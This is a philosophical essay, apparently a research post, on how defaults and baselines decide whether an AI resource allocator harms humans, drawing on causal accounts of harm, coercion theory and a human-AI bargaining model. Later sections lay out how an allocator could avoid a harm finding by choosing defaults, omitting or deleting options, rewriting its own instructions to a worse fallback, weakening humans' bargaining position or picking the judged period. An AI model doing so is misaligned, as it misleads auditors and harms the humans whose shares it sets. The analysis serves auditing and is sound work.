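Tipping works the same way. If Batman decides not to tip a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, the default is a tip and he harms the waiter. If he does the same in a European country where nobody expects a tip, the default is no tip and he doesn't harm the waiter. The equations and utilities can be the same in all these cases, so changing the default is enough to change whether an act counts as harm.

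The paper presents this flexibility as a feature, and it does let people state exactly what they disagree about. But it also means the definition doesn't explain why withholding a caddy's clubs is a harm and withholding a friend's is not, so the modeller has to decide that before starting the calculation.

### The numerical case

Let utility be human holdings divided by 10,000, so that the whole economy is worth 1 and the actual 200 units are worth 0.02. Suppose the default is 0.1, the value of the announced tenth, which the allocator could have chosen. H1 holds because 0.02 is below the default. H2 holds because choosing the actual division rather than the tenth caused humans to have 0.02 rather than 0.1. The tenth would not have left them worse off, so H3 also holds and the allocator has strictly harmed humans.

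Without digital minds, humans would have had 150 units, worth 0.015. If that value is the default, H1 fails and there is no harm. If the only other option in the model is the fallback plan, worth 0.005, H2 fails whatever the default is, because no alternative would have been better for humans.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) adds a measure of how large a harm is. The harm equals the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower, minus the actual utility. Suppose custom calls for a $20 tip but Alice has only $5 in her wallet. She does no harm if she leaves $5. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4, not $19.

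| Default utility | Other divisions in the model (units for humans) | Verdict on giving humans 200 | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 and 1,000 | strict harm | 800 units |
| 0.1 | 50, 1,000 and 10,000 | strict harm | 800 units |
| 0.1 | 50 and 300 | strict harm | 100 units |
| 0.1 | 50 only | no harm (H2 fails) | 0 |
| 0.015 | 50 and 1,000 | no harm (H1 fails) | 0 |

In the second row, the default limits the harm to 800 units. This is an advantage over comparing each act with the best one available, which would put the harm at 9,800 units.

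The results in the table don't depend on what the allocator would otherwise have done. If the tenth is an option, the allocator harms humans even if it would otherwise have followed its fallback plan. This answers Johansson and Risberg's objection about agents who could have left their victim alone. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* discusses a case of this kind, in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. The Joker harms Batman because he could have sprayed neither.

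Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present worth $15 to $20, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits them, and one within the range does neither. With a default range of 150 to 1,000 units, giving humans 200 would be neither a harm nor a benefit. That may describe the case better than calling it a gain of 50 or a loss of 800, but someone still has to choose both ends of the range.

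Adding up harms across a population requires further choices. Beckers and colleagues suggest listing in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately, and adding a penalty if the average harm within a listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. If there were 999 unharmed digital minds for each human, almost any harm to humans would stand out against the general average, but the penalty would apply only if humans were a listed group.

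### What each team says about the other

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* objects that an agent who performs the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug according to clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if the default is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison, not the morally preferable act. Any act is harmless compared with itself, and we can compare the drug with no treatment instead. This is fair, but we learn little from a harm score of zero until we know the default.

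Beckers and colleagues add that if the default is no treatment, leaving every patient untreated harms nobody. In the example of the two treatments, an agent that minimised harm would therefore choose no treatment, under which half the patients die, over treatment 2, which kills a fifth. Richens and colleagues don't minimise harm alone, so their agent makes this choice only if λ is above 3. However, they think a fairly large λ is appropriate in medicine, and they try values of 10 and 100 in a study of doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. (They find that a somewhat lower dose than the most effective one would reduce harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.)

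Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative at once, and take being cured as the default. By this measure, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because a fifth of those who get it die and treatment 2 would have saved four in five of them. Treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and colleagues find it odd to say that treatment 1 harms people who would have died without it. Doctors normally call a drug less effective in such cases rather than harmful.

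In their best counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to rescue him. If the officer tries, one enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier, and if he doesn't, another will. The officer stays on the bank, so the second sharpshooter kills the soldier and the first never fires. If we hold fixed that the first never fired and imagine a rescue attempt, the soldier survives. The officer's decision therefore counts as a cause of the death, and with survival as the default, he counts as having strictly harmed the soldier, who would have died whatever the officer did.

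The step that correctly made A responsible for its cut also leads to this verdict. Suppose an allocator can either leave human savings in one bank, where B will seize them, or move them to another, where a third allocator, C, will seize them. If the default is that humans keep their savings, the definition implies that the allocator harms humans either way. The definition therefore works well for an allocator that takes the units itself but is too harsh on one that merely fails to prevent the loss.

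Richens and colleagues also object to using one default utility for everyone who affects a person. In their example, Eve robs Bob, but would not have dared if Alice had given him a golf club. For the robbery to count as harm, the default must be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice also harmed him by keeping a club she had no duty to give. Default actions avoid this problem, because we can choose one for Alice and another for Eve. This seems important for the numerical case, since an allocator that announced a tenth may owe humans a different amount from one that announced nothing.

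A definition that uses a default utility can also fail to count a theft as harm. If Alice steals from Bob and Eve then reimburses him, Bob ends up at his default, so H1 fails and Alice did no harm by this definition. Likewise, an allocator could take 100 units from humans and not count as harming them because a charity replaced the units.

Both teams accept that the definition with H1 to H3 can take too long to compute when a model has many variables. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small, but Richens and colleagues doubt it because even their drug model allows a continuous range of doses.

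### Later work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 develop or criticise definitions of harm that compare a decision with a default. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an AI system expects from a decision as how much more utility it expects a baseline decision would have produced. It shows that outsiders can bound this figure using the system's behaviour, which might help an auditor who can't inspect an allocator directly.

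Actual harm is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe what happens to the same person under two different decisions. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) considers a judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. Whether releasing him caused a crime that supervision would have prevented depends on what he would have done in both cases, so nobody can determine the expected penalty for this kind of harm from data without further assumptions.

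In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) train decision rules with a penalty for the proportion of people who do worse than they would have under a reference action. The user can specify this action in advance or take it from a baseline policy. In a made-up example with four patients, performing surgery at both of two stages gives a total outcome of 30 but does worse than medication half the time. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the harm rate. Estimating such rates from real data requires an assumption about how closely a person's outcomes under the two actions are correlated, and Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

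If the reference action changes over time, a series of changes can each pass a test for harm and still leave most people worse off than at the start. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give a hypothetical example with three options for tuberculosis patients: no treatment, weak antibiotics and strong antibiotics. They compare the options in pairs by the proportion of patients who would do worse. By this test, strong antibiotics are at least as good as no treatment, and weak antibiotics are at least as good as strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment, so the comparisons form a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a cycle.

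An allocator that treated last year's division as this year's default could also return to where it started. Suppose three groups of humans, equal in size, hold 100, 200 and 300 units. The next year they get 200, 300 and 100, the year after that 300, 100 and 200, and then the original amounts. Each change harms one group and benefits two, so the allocator can report every year that most humans gained, though after three years nobody has. The formula with a default action avoids such cycles as long as the default stays fixed, because every option then gets a single score.

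### What the modeller has to choose

Neither team offers a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the practitioner to choose both the default and which causal routes to ignore. Beckers and colleagues call for empirical and philosophical work on what determines the default, and accept in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that reasonable people will disagree about it.

The options included in the model matter as much as the default. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* illustrates this with a rescue case from Shiffrin, in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a river and breaks her arm. If the only alternative in the model is to let Betty drown, Veronica hasn't harmed her, whatever the default. If the model also includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, and the default is to be safe and uninjured, Veronica has harmed her. People may disagree about whether such a rescue was possible,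 or about what a self-driving car could have done before a crash, which is another of the paper's examples.

An allocator that builds the model can avoid a finding of harm without misreporting anyone's holdings. It could set the default at 0.015, or keep it at 0.1 and leave the announced tenth off the list because it never seriously considered giving that much. Humans could also list the tenth when the allocator had no way to give it. An auditor could check whether 1,000 units were available, but would need another basis for choosing between defaults of 0.1 and 0.015.

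## Defaults set by prediction and defaults set by morality

A default of 0.015 is a prediction about ordinary growth that an economist could try to check. A default of 0.1 is the announced tenth, which humans have never held and the allocator was not going to give them. Humans who insist on 0.1 as the default presumably mean that the allocator owed it to them.

A baseline is empirical if it depends on what was, would have been or was likely to be the case, and moralized if it depends on what others owed the person. Philosophers have examined this difference closely in a debate about coercion. On most accounts, people coerce others with threats and not with offers. A threat proposes to make someone worse off and an offer proposes to make them better off, so a theory of coercion, like a theory of harm, has to specify a baseline.

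### Threats and offers

A robber and a holiday salesman both propose to treat people one way if they pay and another way if they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* describes a standard way to tell threats from offers, which is to compare the result the recipient would like less with the baseline. The robber is making a threat because he will hurt a passer-by who keeps her money, and people who keep their money normally come to no harm. The salesman is making an offer because a customer who doesn't pay just goes without a holiday, as people who don't pay for one normally do.

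Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article on coercion began the modern debate, took the baseline to be the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean either predicted or morally required, and the two meanings give different baselines in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The owner would otherwise beat him as usual, so the proposal is an offer relative to the predicted course of events. But it is a threat relative to the morally required course, in which nobody beats him or owns him.

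Nozick thought it was a threat, because when the two baselines differ we should use the one the recipient prefers. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) discusses another of Nozick's examples, in which the same rule selects the predicted baseline. A drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell no drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the new demand is a threat.

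Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to set the baseline in every case, even when prediction and morality agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that most workers would prefer to collect their wages without working, so an ordinary warning that shirkers will lose their jobs would become a coercive threat. Nozick's narrower rule avoids this problem, but it fails when an allocator divides resources between groups, because it gives two baselines for the same division. Humans would choose the announced tenth, while digital minds would choose the equal split per head, which leaves humans with 10 units.

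### A rescue for $10,000

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is still the usual starting point for moralized theories, considered several ways to set a baseline. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university handout on his work, lists three. A statistical test sets the baseline from a prediction of what would normally happen to the recipient, a moral test from what they have a right to, and a phenomenological test from how the proposal feels to them.

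In the handout's example, someone proposes to rescue a drowning swimmer if the swimmer agrees to pay $10,000. On the statistical test this is an offer, because the swimmer would otherwise drown. But if the rescuer has a duty to save the swimmer for free, it is a threat on the moral test, because the rescuer proposes to withhold something the swimmer has a right to. A swimmer who pays ends up better off than predicted but worse off than morality requires. Both descriptions are correct, and learning more about the water or the rescuer's intentions would not settle which one to use.

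According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout from the same course, Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they normally are, yet is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a different empirical test, which asks how the recipient would have fared without the proposer's intervention. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods from him at any price. Without the rescuer, the swimmer would drown, so the rescue is again an offer. Immerman proposes a similar test for harm, comparing how a person fares with how they would have fared had the agent left them alone. By that test, a rescuer who swims away because the swimmer won't pay does the swimmer no harm.

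Frankfurt thought that refusing to confer a benefit can amount to a threat if the recipient can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline, and faces an unfair price. The swimmer meets the first two conditions, and also meets the third if $10,000 is too much for a few minutes' swimming. But calling a price unfair is a moral judgment, so Frankfurt's test is only partly empirical. Zimmerman objects to requiring that the proposer take improper advantage. His example is a donor who threatens to stop funding a college unless it admits more women. The donor has no duty to give, and admitting more women may be just, but Zimmerman still thinks the threat is coercive.

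An allocator could make a proposal much like the rescuer's. Suppose it asks humans to sign away any claim to the announced tenth. If they sign, it will give them 200 units, and if they refuse, it will follow its fallback plan and give them 50. The proposal is an offer relative to the fallback plan, because refusing leaves humans no worse off than the plan would. If they have a right to the 100 units they started with, it is a threat, because refusing leaves them 50 units short of what they are due. If they have a right only to an equal share per head, it is an offer, because refusing leaves them 40 units above what they are due.

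Even if it is a threat, it may not coerce them, because Wertheimer also required that the recipient have no reasonable choice but to give in. Humans can live on 50 units, so they might reasonably refuse and go on demanding the tenth. If the fallback plan gave them only 30, refusing would hardly be reasonable.

### Taking what nobody owns

Nozick used a baseline again in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to explain how people can come to own land or minerals that nobody owned before. John Locke had written that someone who takes resources from the commons must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick's version of this proviso lets people appropriate a resource if nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed in common use. People without property therefore have a complaint only if they would have fared better in a world without private property, and Nozick thought few of them would.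 Even someone who starves because nobody will hire them has no complaint if they would also have starved on the commons.

Suppose humans get their original 100 units from land open to everyone. Digital minds fence off all of it, raise output to 10,000 units and pay humans 101. This satisfies the proviso, because humans are one unit better off than they would have been on the open land.

Cohen (1985) objected in *Nozick on Appropriation* that this comparison ignores every other arrangement people could have made. Humans might have fenced off the land themselves and charged digital minds rent, or each side might have taken half. If the two sides had owned the land jointly, neither could have fenced it without the other's consent. If they had agreed to split the gain of 9,900 units equally, humans would have 5,050, far more than the payment of 101.

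The proviso uses an empirical baseline, since it concerns how people would have fared if the land had stayed open. But choosing that baseline instead of joint ownership involves the moral assumption that nobody owned the land, so whoever took it first could have it. Allocators that compare their divisions with "no digital minds" or "no allocation" face the same objection. Even if they correctly predict what would have happened in each case, they still have to defend choosing one baseline over the others.

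If the proviso instead required that nobody be worse off than under any alternative, hardly any appropriation could satisfy it, because each side would usually do best by owning everything itself. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, Initial Acquisition* accepts Cohen's claim that nobody can satisfy the proviso and, following the libertarian Jan Narveson, concludes that we should drop it. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* keeps a version of the proviso and concludes that nobody has ever appropriated any natural resources. So the difficulty of satisfying a proviso can support either unlimited rights to appropriate or none. Which conclusion we draw depends on whether we are more confident that existing property is legitimate or that owners must not leave others worse off.

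### A just order as the baseline

Thomas Pogge made a moralized baseline central to the debate about world poverty. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argued that rich countries harm the global poor by imposing economic rules on them that predictably leave many people's human rights unfulfilled, although feasible reforms would prevent much of this. He compared the situation of the poor with the one they would have under minimally just institutions, so he did not need to show that they were worse off than their ancestors or than they would have been without any global order.

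Pogge wanted to persuade people who accept a strict duty not to harm others but doubt that they have strong duties to help them. His critics replied that he had relabelled injustice as harm. If "the rich harm the poor" means that the rules leave the poor with less than justice requires, a libertarian who accepts only a duty not to harm people has not agreed to anything about justice. The libertarian can accept Pogge's definition of harm but deny that the duty not to harm people in that sense is especially strict.

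This objection is strong but does not make Pogge's claim empty. He also requires that the rich help to impose the rules, that the resulting poverty be foreseeable, and that other rules be feasible. These three conditions are factual, and people who agree about justice can disagree about whether they are met. On his account, a country that took no part in making or enforcing the rules would not harm the poor, however unjust their situation.

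A baseline of this kind also avoids the non-identity problem, because we don't have to ask how the same people would have fared under another policy. Under the earlier accounts of harm, even in combination, the newborns who get 50 units when their parents had 200 have no complaint. If justice requires each generation to leave the next as much as it had itself, the allocator has left them 150 units short. But Pogge's standard is minimal and might be satisfied at 50 units. His critics could also say, with some reason, that the newborns have suffered an injustice and that calling it harm adds nothing.

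### What humans are due

In the numerical case, a moralized baseline does not always favour humans. If they were promised a tenth of the resources, they are due 1,000 units. They are due 100 if people are entitled to the property they already held, and 10 if everyone has an equal claim. The table assumes that the humans' claim comes first when it rests on the promise or on existing property, and that digital minds are due everything else.

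| Basis of the claim | Due to humans | Humans with 200 | Due to digital minds | Digital minds with 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of a tenth | 1,000 | 800 short | 9,000 | 800 over |
| Property held before | 100 | 100 over | 9,900 | 100 short |
| Equal claims per head | 10 | 190 over | 9,990 | 190 short |

These baselines divide the whole economy, so anything one side receives above its due comes out of the other side's due. Under the existing-property and equal-claims baselines, an allocator that gives humans 200 units therefore harms digital minds. Both sides can gain relative to an empirical baseline. Before digital minds arrived, humans had 100 units and digital minds had none, so compared with that situation, the allocation leaves both better off.

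The moral claims can also be combined. Suppose humans have a right to keep their original 100 units and everyone has an equal claim to the 9,900 added since. Humans are then due 109.9 units, 90.1 fewer than the allocator has given them. If digital minds own everything they produced, a promise to give humans 1,000 units may have been a promise to give away the digital minds' property. Such a promise might leave humans with a complaint against the allocator, but it would hardly give them a right to the units.

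A moralized baseline can therefore hide a serious loss. If an allocator cut humans from 100 units to 10 because 10 was their due under the principle of equal claims, it would not have harmed them on a moralized account, even though 10 units is far below subsistence. A supporter of the account could answer that an equal split ignores need and so cannot be what humans are due. That is a good reason to reject the equal split, but most people would call mass starvation a harm before deciding how to divide the economy fairly.

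### The charge of circularity

Suppose humans complain that the division wrongs them because it harms them by 800 units. They measure that harm from a baseline of 1,000, which they justify by saying the allocator owed them 1,000. Their argument is then circular, because it assumes that the allocator wronged them by giving them less, which the harm was supposed to help establish.

Socialists and defenders of free markets have long disagreed about whether employers coerce workers who must accept low wages or starve. Both sides think that coercion would count against the wage system. Zimmerman objected that, on a moralized account of coercion, we would have to decide whether the system was just before we could know whether it was coercive, and by then nobody would care about the answer.

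He also thinks a moralized account wrongly explains why coercion is bad. Coercion is wrong, other things being equal, because it undermines freedom. The robber frustrates his victim's desire not to have to choose between her money and her life, and we can explain this without mentioning her rights. Zimmerman notes a parallel in John Harris's discussion of a drunk who falls face down in a puddle while a bystander does nothing. D'Arcy had argued that a death can be a consequence of someone's inaction because they had a duty to act. Harris replied that the bystander has a duty to act precisely because the drunk will otherwise die.

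Supporters of moralized accounts can point to pairs of cases in which a right alone seems to determine whether someone is coerced. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, describes two pharmacists who each refuse to hand over urgently needed medicine unless the customer pays $50. One runs a private pharmacy and is charging a fair price. The other works for a public service that must supply the medicine free, and wants a bribe. Only the public pharmacist's customer seems to have a good case for demanding the money back on the grounds of coercion. Garnett acknowledges that such cases will always differ in some non-moral way, such as who pays the pharmacist's salary, but the argument is that this difference matters only because it gives one customer a right to free medicine.

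Other pairs favour the opposite view. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman as surely as a robber coerces his victim, even though the officer's threat is legitimate. Likewise, a prison sentence can harm a burglar who has no right to avoid it.

For the same reason, Garnett suggests that there are two concepts of coercion. In the first, coercion is a wrong and depends on people's rights. In the second, it is subjection to somebody else's will, which is bad for a person even if nobody has violated a right. In one of his examples, somebody in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far less than its market price, to a buyer who did not cause the poverty. The buyer may have violated no right, but the seller's life still goes worse for being subject to the buyer's will.

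If we separate two concepts of harm in the same way, humans with 200 units might be able to complain of a broken obligation without having suffered any setback in well-being. If an equal split reduced people to 10 units, they would have suffered a terrible setback, even if they were due no more. This avoids the circularity, because the setback can be a reason against the split without assuming that the split is wrong. But it also means that humans cannot use the rights-based concept to get the 800 units and then claim the special weight that belongs to setbacks.

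A more modest reply is available when a right has an independent source. If the allocator made a binding promise, we can establish that without first deciding whether the division harms anyone. The harm then doesn't explain why breaking the promise was wrong, but we can still use it to measure what humans lost and how much compensation would make up for the loss. A defender of moralized baselines can reasonably settle for this. They would still have to explain when an announcement gives people a claim, because that can't be derived from the meaning of "harm".

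Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, links the search for baselines to a focus on how a threat changes the victim's situation. Anderson instead explains coercion by how one person uses greater power to restrict what another can do. That approach is less useful for harm, which is about what happens to the victim. A non-comparative account of harm avoids the problem only if we can set its threshold without asking what people are due.

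### Past injustice in an empirical baseline

Empirical baselines have the opposite problem, because a long injustice can become the standard for judging later conduct. The slave owner's proposal looks generous only because he has beaten the slave every morning until now. If he had beaten him less often, the same proposal would look worse on a statistical test. In some cases, Zimmerman tries to avoid this without appealing to rights by asking what the recipient could have had if the proposer were not actively holding them back.

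The numerical case assumes that humans divide their holding evenly. Suppose instead that one of ten humans holds 91 of the 100 units because her grandparents seized the others' land, and the other nine hold one unit each. If an allocator doubles every holding, everyone benefits on a before-and-after comparison, but she gains 91 units and the others gain one each. Comparing the result with ordinary growth doesn't correct for the seizure either, since growth would presumably have started from the same holdings.

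Digital minds could lose out in the same way. Suppose they had worked for years without owning anything, and the allocator then gave them 1% of what they produced. They would be better off than they were before, and better off than if nothing had changed. But if they were entitled to most of what they produced, they would be getting a very small part of what they were due. An allocator that used only empirical baselines could report a gain for every group in the economy without considering who was entitled to what.

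If both kinds of baseline have serious faults, we might conclude that every division harms someone by some comparison and that none of these comparisons means much. A similar problem arises in the debate about coercion. In 1923 the legal theorist Robert Hale argued that property is coercive because the state uses force to help owners keep other people out. Matt Zwolinski replies in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026) that by the same reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. If coercion is everywhere, the word no longer helps us decide which arrangements to criticise. But Zwolinski also rejects the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is by definition never coercive, because that view will convince only people who already accept the libertarian account of rights.

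He proposes to identify coercion without moral judgment and then ask how much it matters. It matters less if people have good alternatives, if their vital interests are safe and if power is widely dispersed. A company town may therefore be much more objectionable than a competitive market with a decent safety net, although both involve coercion in his sense.

Zwolinski's subject is coercion, but an auditor could treat the numerical case in the same way. The auditor would record how far the 200 units are above subsistence and ordinary growth, and how far they are below the announced tenth. Deciding how much each figure matters would still require a view about what the allocator owed the recipients, but people who disagreed about that could accept the same figures.

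## Allocators that create the alternative they cite

The allocator can change the 50 units of its fallback plan more easily than any other figure in the numerical case. An allocator that says "without this allocation you would have had 50" is describing its own intentions. Allocator A could at least point to a rival that was about to make the same cut.

Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, discusses an extreme version of this defence from Alastair Norcross. Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight has been learning techniques to control his anger, and without them he would have torn off Phil's arms. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the choking benefits Phil. Immerman thinks Phil would naturally reply that he would have been much better off if Knight had left him alone.

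Knight's alternative is bad only because of what he was disposed to do. An allocator can also produce a bad alternative by removing better options or by weakening the people it deals with.

### Adopting a worse plan

An allocator loses almost nothing by adopting a plan it never carries out. If it lowers its fallback from 50 units to 10 and still gives humans 200, the benefit it can claim rises from 150 units to 190, though humans receive the same amount. Bluffing about the fallback would not raise the benefit, because the counterfactual account depends on what the allocator would really have done. But an AI system might be able to commit itself to the lower fallback by rewriting its own instructions, and its records would then support its claim.

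Suppose the allocator would have handed over the announced tenth, 1,000 units, if it had neither adopted the fallback plan nor chosen the actual division. Without the division, humans would have had 50 units instead of 200, so the division benefits them by 150. Without the plan, they would still have had 200, so adopting it neither harms nor benefits them. On Feit's theory of plural harm, the two decisions together harm humans by 800 units, although neither harms them alone.

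This result seems right, and since one allocator made both decisions, nobody has to divide the blame. But the result still depends on the allocator's other dispositions. If a mean allocator would have given humans 60 units had it made neither the plan nor the division, the two decisions together benefit them by 140 units.

### Removing better options

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* includes an example in which the maker of a self-driving car has limited what the car can do. The car detects a stationary vehicle on a highway and will hit it in eight seconds. The maker assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take control, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. Instead, it steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the other vehicle and injured both drivers much more severely.

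In such cases, the maker allowed the car only to do nothing or hit the fence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* assigns Bob a utility of 0 if the cars collide, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 1 if he is unhurt, and takes being unhurt as the default. With only those two responses in the model, hitting the fence harms Bob but does not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. The maker can therefore argue that the harm was justified.

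Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again. If we add alerting him as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harms him. Beckers and colleagues do not try to settle the dispute.

Part of the disagreement is about Bob's driving, but the maker is also relying on a limit that it built in. By the time the car met the stationary vehicle, alerting Bob was not an option. A model with two options therefore describes the car's decision correctly but leaves out the maker's earlier decision to design a car that gives no warning when fewer than ten seconds are left.

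Suppose an allocator's rules let it give humans either 50 units or 200. It can truthfully report that 200 was the most it could give. But if the allocator itself wrote those rules last year and deleted an option to give 1,000, we should also compare deleting that option with keeping it. An auditor can correct a model that leaves out an available option, but if the allocator has really removed the option, the auditor has to examine the earlier decision to remove it.

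There can be good reasons to remove an option. Many drivers might react worse than Bob thinks he would, and a late warning could make them more dangerous. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* mentions a similar dispute about a hospital that uses an AI system to look for tumours in brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The hospital might argue that using the system is the best policy, so we should compare the patient's death only with outcomes possible under that policy.

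This is a reasonable defence of adopting the system, but it doesn't show that the missed tumour did the patient no harm. An allocator that makes the same argument also has to specify whom its policy was best for. A rule that always gives humans 200 units may be best for the economy as a whole, but not for humans if a rule that gave them 1,000 was available.

### Weakening the other side

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humans and AI over how to share resources. It distinguishes the no-interaction baseline, which is how each side would fare without the other, from the disagreement point, which is how each side would fare if bargaining failed. For humans, the no-interaction baseline is their situation before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which for humans can be worse than what they had before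 AI.

In the version Mohseni uses for calculations, humans with a share x of all resources get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is about 0.63. If AI makes resources 100 times as productive, a 1% share is enough to restore that payoff. In the numerical case, 1% is 100 units, which is what humans had at the start.

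Now suppose that failed bargaining would cost humans half of their earlier payoff. A share of about 0.38%, or 38 units, would leave them exactly as well off as having no deal. Any deal above 38 units is therefore better for them than no deal, but any deal below 100 leaves them worse off than they were before AI. They could freely accept 60 units and still have lost by dealing with AI. (The formula has no subsistence level, so it allows deals slightly below the 40 units that humans need to survive in the numerical case.)

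The lowest deal humans would accept depends on how much they would lose without one. They would refuse anything below 100 units if they lost nothing when bargaining failed, but would accept about 7 if they lost 90% of their earlier payoff.

But a deal that humans would accept is not necessarily the deal they would get. In Mohseni's model, the two sides settle on the share that maximises

(human gain)^(1−p) × (AI gain)^p,

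where each gain is measured from that side's disagreement point and p, between 0 and 1, is the AI's bargaining power. An AI that does not care about humans gives them resources only because it produces less without them. Suppose humans need only a tiny share to keep working. If the AI could produce nothing without them, the formula gives humans less than 100 units only when p is above about 0.99. If the AI could be 90% as productive without them, p needs to be above about 0.91, and if it could be 98% as productive, about 0.54.

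High productivity therefore protects humans until the AI hardly needs them. Mohseni assumes the AI's independence and bargaining power both increase with its capability. He shows that as p approaches 1, humans get the larger of their disagreement payoff and the payoff from the share that keeps their labour and institutions going.

An AI can worsen the humans' disagreement point without fighting them. Mohseni points out that if it outbids them for land, energy and materials, they have less to live on when bargaining fails. Suppose an allocator buys the land that produced the humans' 100 units, then offers them 60 and says that they would otherwise have 38. The 38 may be accurate, but it depends on the allocator's own purchases. Those purchases have the same effect even if the allocator wanted the land for another use and did not intend to weaken anyone.

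Dividing humans into groups also weakens them. If the AI can buy what it needs from any one of several identical groups, they will undercut each other until the seller gets only its disagreement payoff, no matter how much the AI needs what they supply.

Mohseni accepts one objection to the claim that humans end up worse off. An AI that does not need humans might leave them alone, in which case they would keep what they had even if bargaining failed. He replies that an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources. He compares outcomes with the situation before AI because people who hope for a lasting partnership with AI expect it to leave humans better off. He does not claim that this is the right standard for judging a deal.

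In the numerical case, humans get 200 units, which leaves them better off than before AI. But the fallback plan would leave them with 50. If they had to bargain with that as the alternative, they might accept 60, and the allocator could call it a gain of 10.

### An allocator that does nothing

Immerman's solution is the worse-than-nothing account, on which you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Phil would have been unhurt if Knight had done nothing to him, so the choking harms him. Similarly, suppose humans would keep their original 100 units if the allocator did nothing. Cutting their share to 60 units then harms them by 40, even if the allocator would otherwise have cut it to 50.

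Immerman argues that a baseline should be neutral, because otherwise a terrible act can still compare well with a worse one. He treats leaving someone alone as neutral, which doesn't require deciding what the agent ought to do. He rejects using the least that morality requires as the baseline, because a required act can still do harm. If a parent can stop a dog from attacking a toddler only by throwing a rock at the dog, the parent has a duty to throw it, but doing so still harms the dog.

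Immerman's account handles a fallback plan well if the allocator would have to carry it out itself. Like Eggleston's similar test, it works less well if the plan runs automatically. In one of Immerman's examples, someone poisons your drink, then changes their mind and knocks the glass out of your hand, causing a minor injury. He thinks knocking the glass away benefits you because it prevents the harm that person had set up. An allocator could likewise write a program that cuts humans from 100 units to 50 unless the allocator steps in. If it then steps in and gives them 60, they are better off than if it had done nothing at that point.

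We can avoid this result by starting the comparison earlier. If the allocator had done nothing from the beginning, including not writing the program, humans would have kept 100 units. But Immerman's account compares what the agent does with doing nothing during the same period, so we have to decide which period to judge. Immerman notices this in a case where Batman gives Robin golf clubs and then takes them back. Batman harms Robin if we judge only the period when he takes them back, but not if we judge the whole period.

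An allocator would have a reason to choose the period that made its actions look best. If it had raised humans' holding from 100 units to 1,000 and then taken back 800, it could measure over the whole period, in which the holding rose from 100 units to 200. If it had written the harmful program, it could measure from the moment it intervened.

Two allocators could also give each other an excuse by agreeing that if either holds back, the other will cut humans to 50 units. Immerman discusses two gangsters with orders to kill the same politician. He defends the verdict that the gangster who kills the politician does not harm him, since the other would have killed him anyway. But he also allows us to ask whether a set of actions is harmful. If neither allocator had acted, humans would have kept their units, so the agreement and the cut together harm them.

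Immerman's worse-than-nothing account faces a more serious difficulty when people already depend on the agent. Immerman considers a man who adopts a dog and neglects it. Neglect is a way of doing nothing to the dog, so on this account the man fails to benefit the dog but does not harm it. Immerman replies that neglect can still be very wrong, partly because the owner took on an obligation to look after the dog.

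Suppose an allocator controls everything humans live on, and they get nothing unless it pays them. On Immerman's account, paying them 10 units is a benefit, although they need 40 to survive. He could still say that the allocator had done something terribly wrong. But if the allocator took control of those resources itself, doing nothing is no longer a neutral comparison, because it means withholding what people need, and the allocator created the conditions in which that kills them.

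### Fixing the baseline in advance

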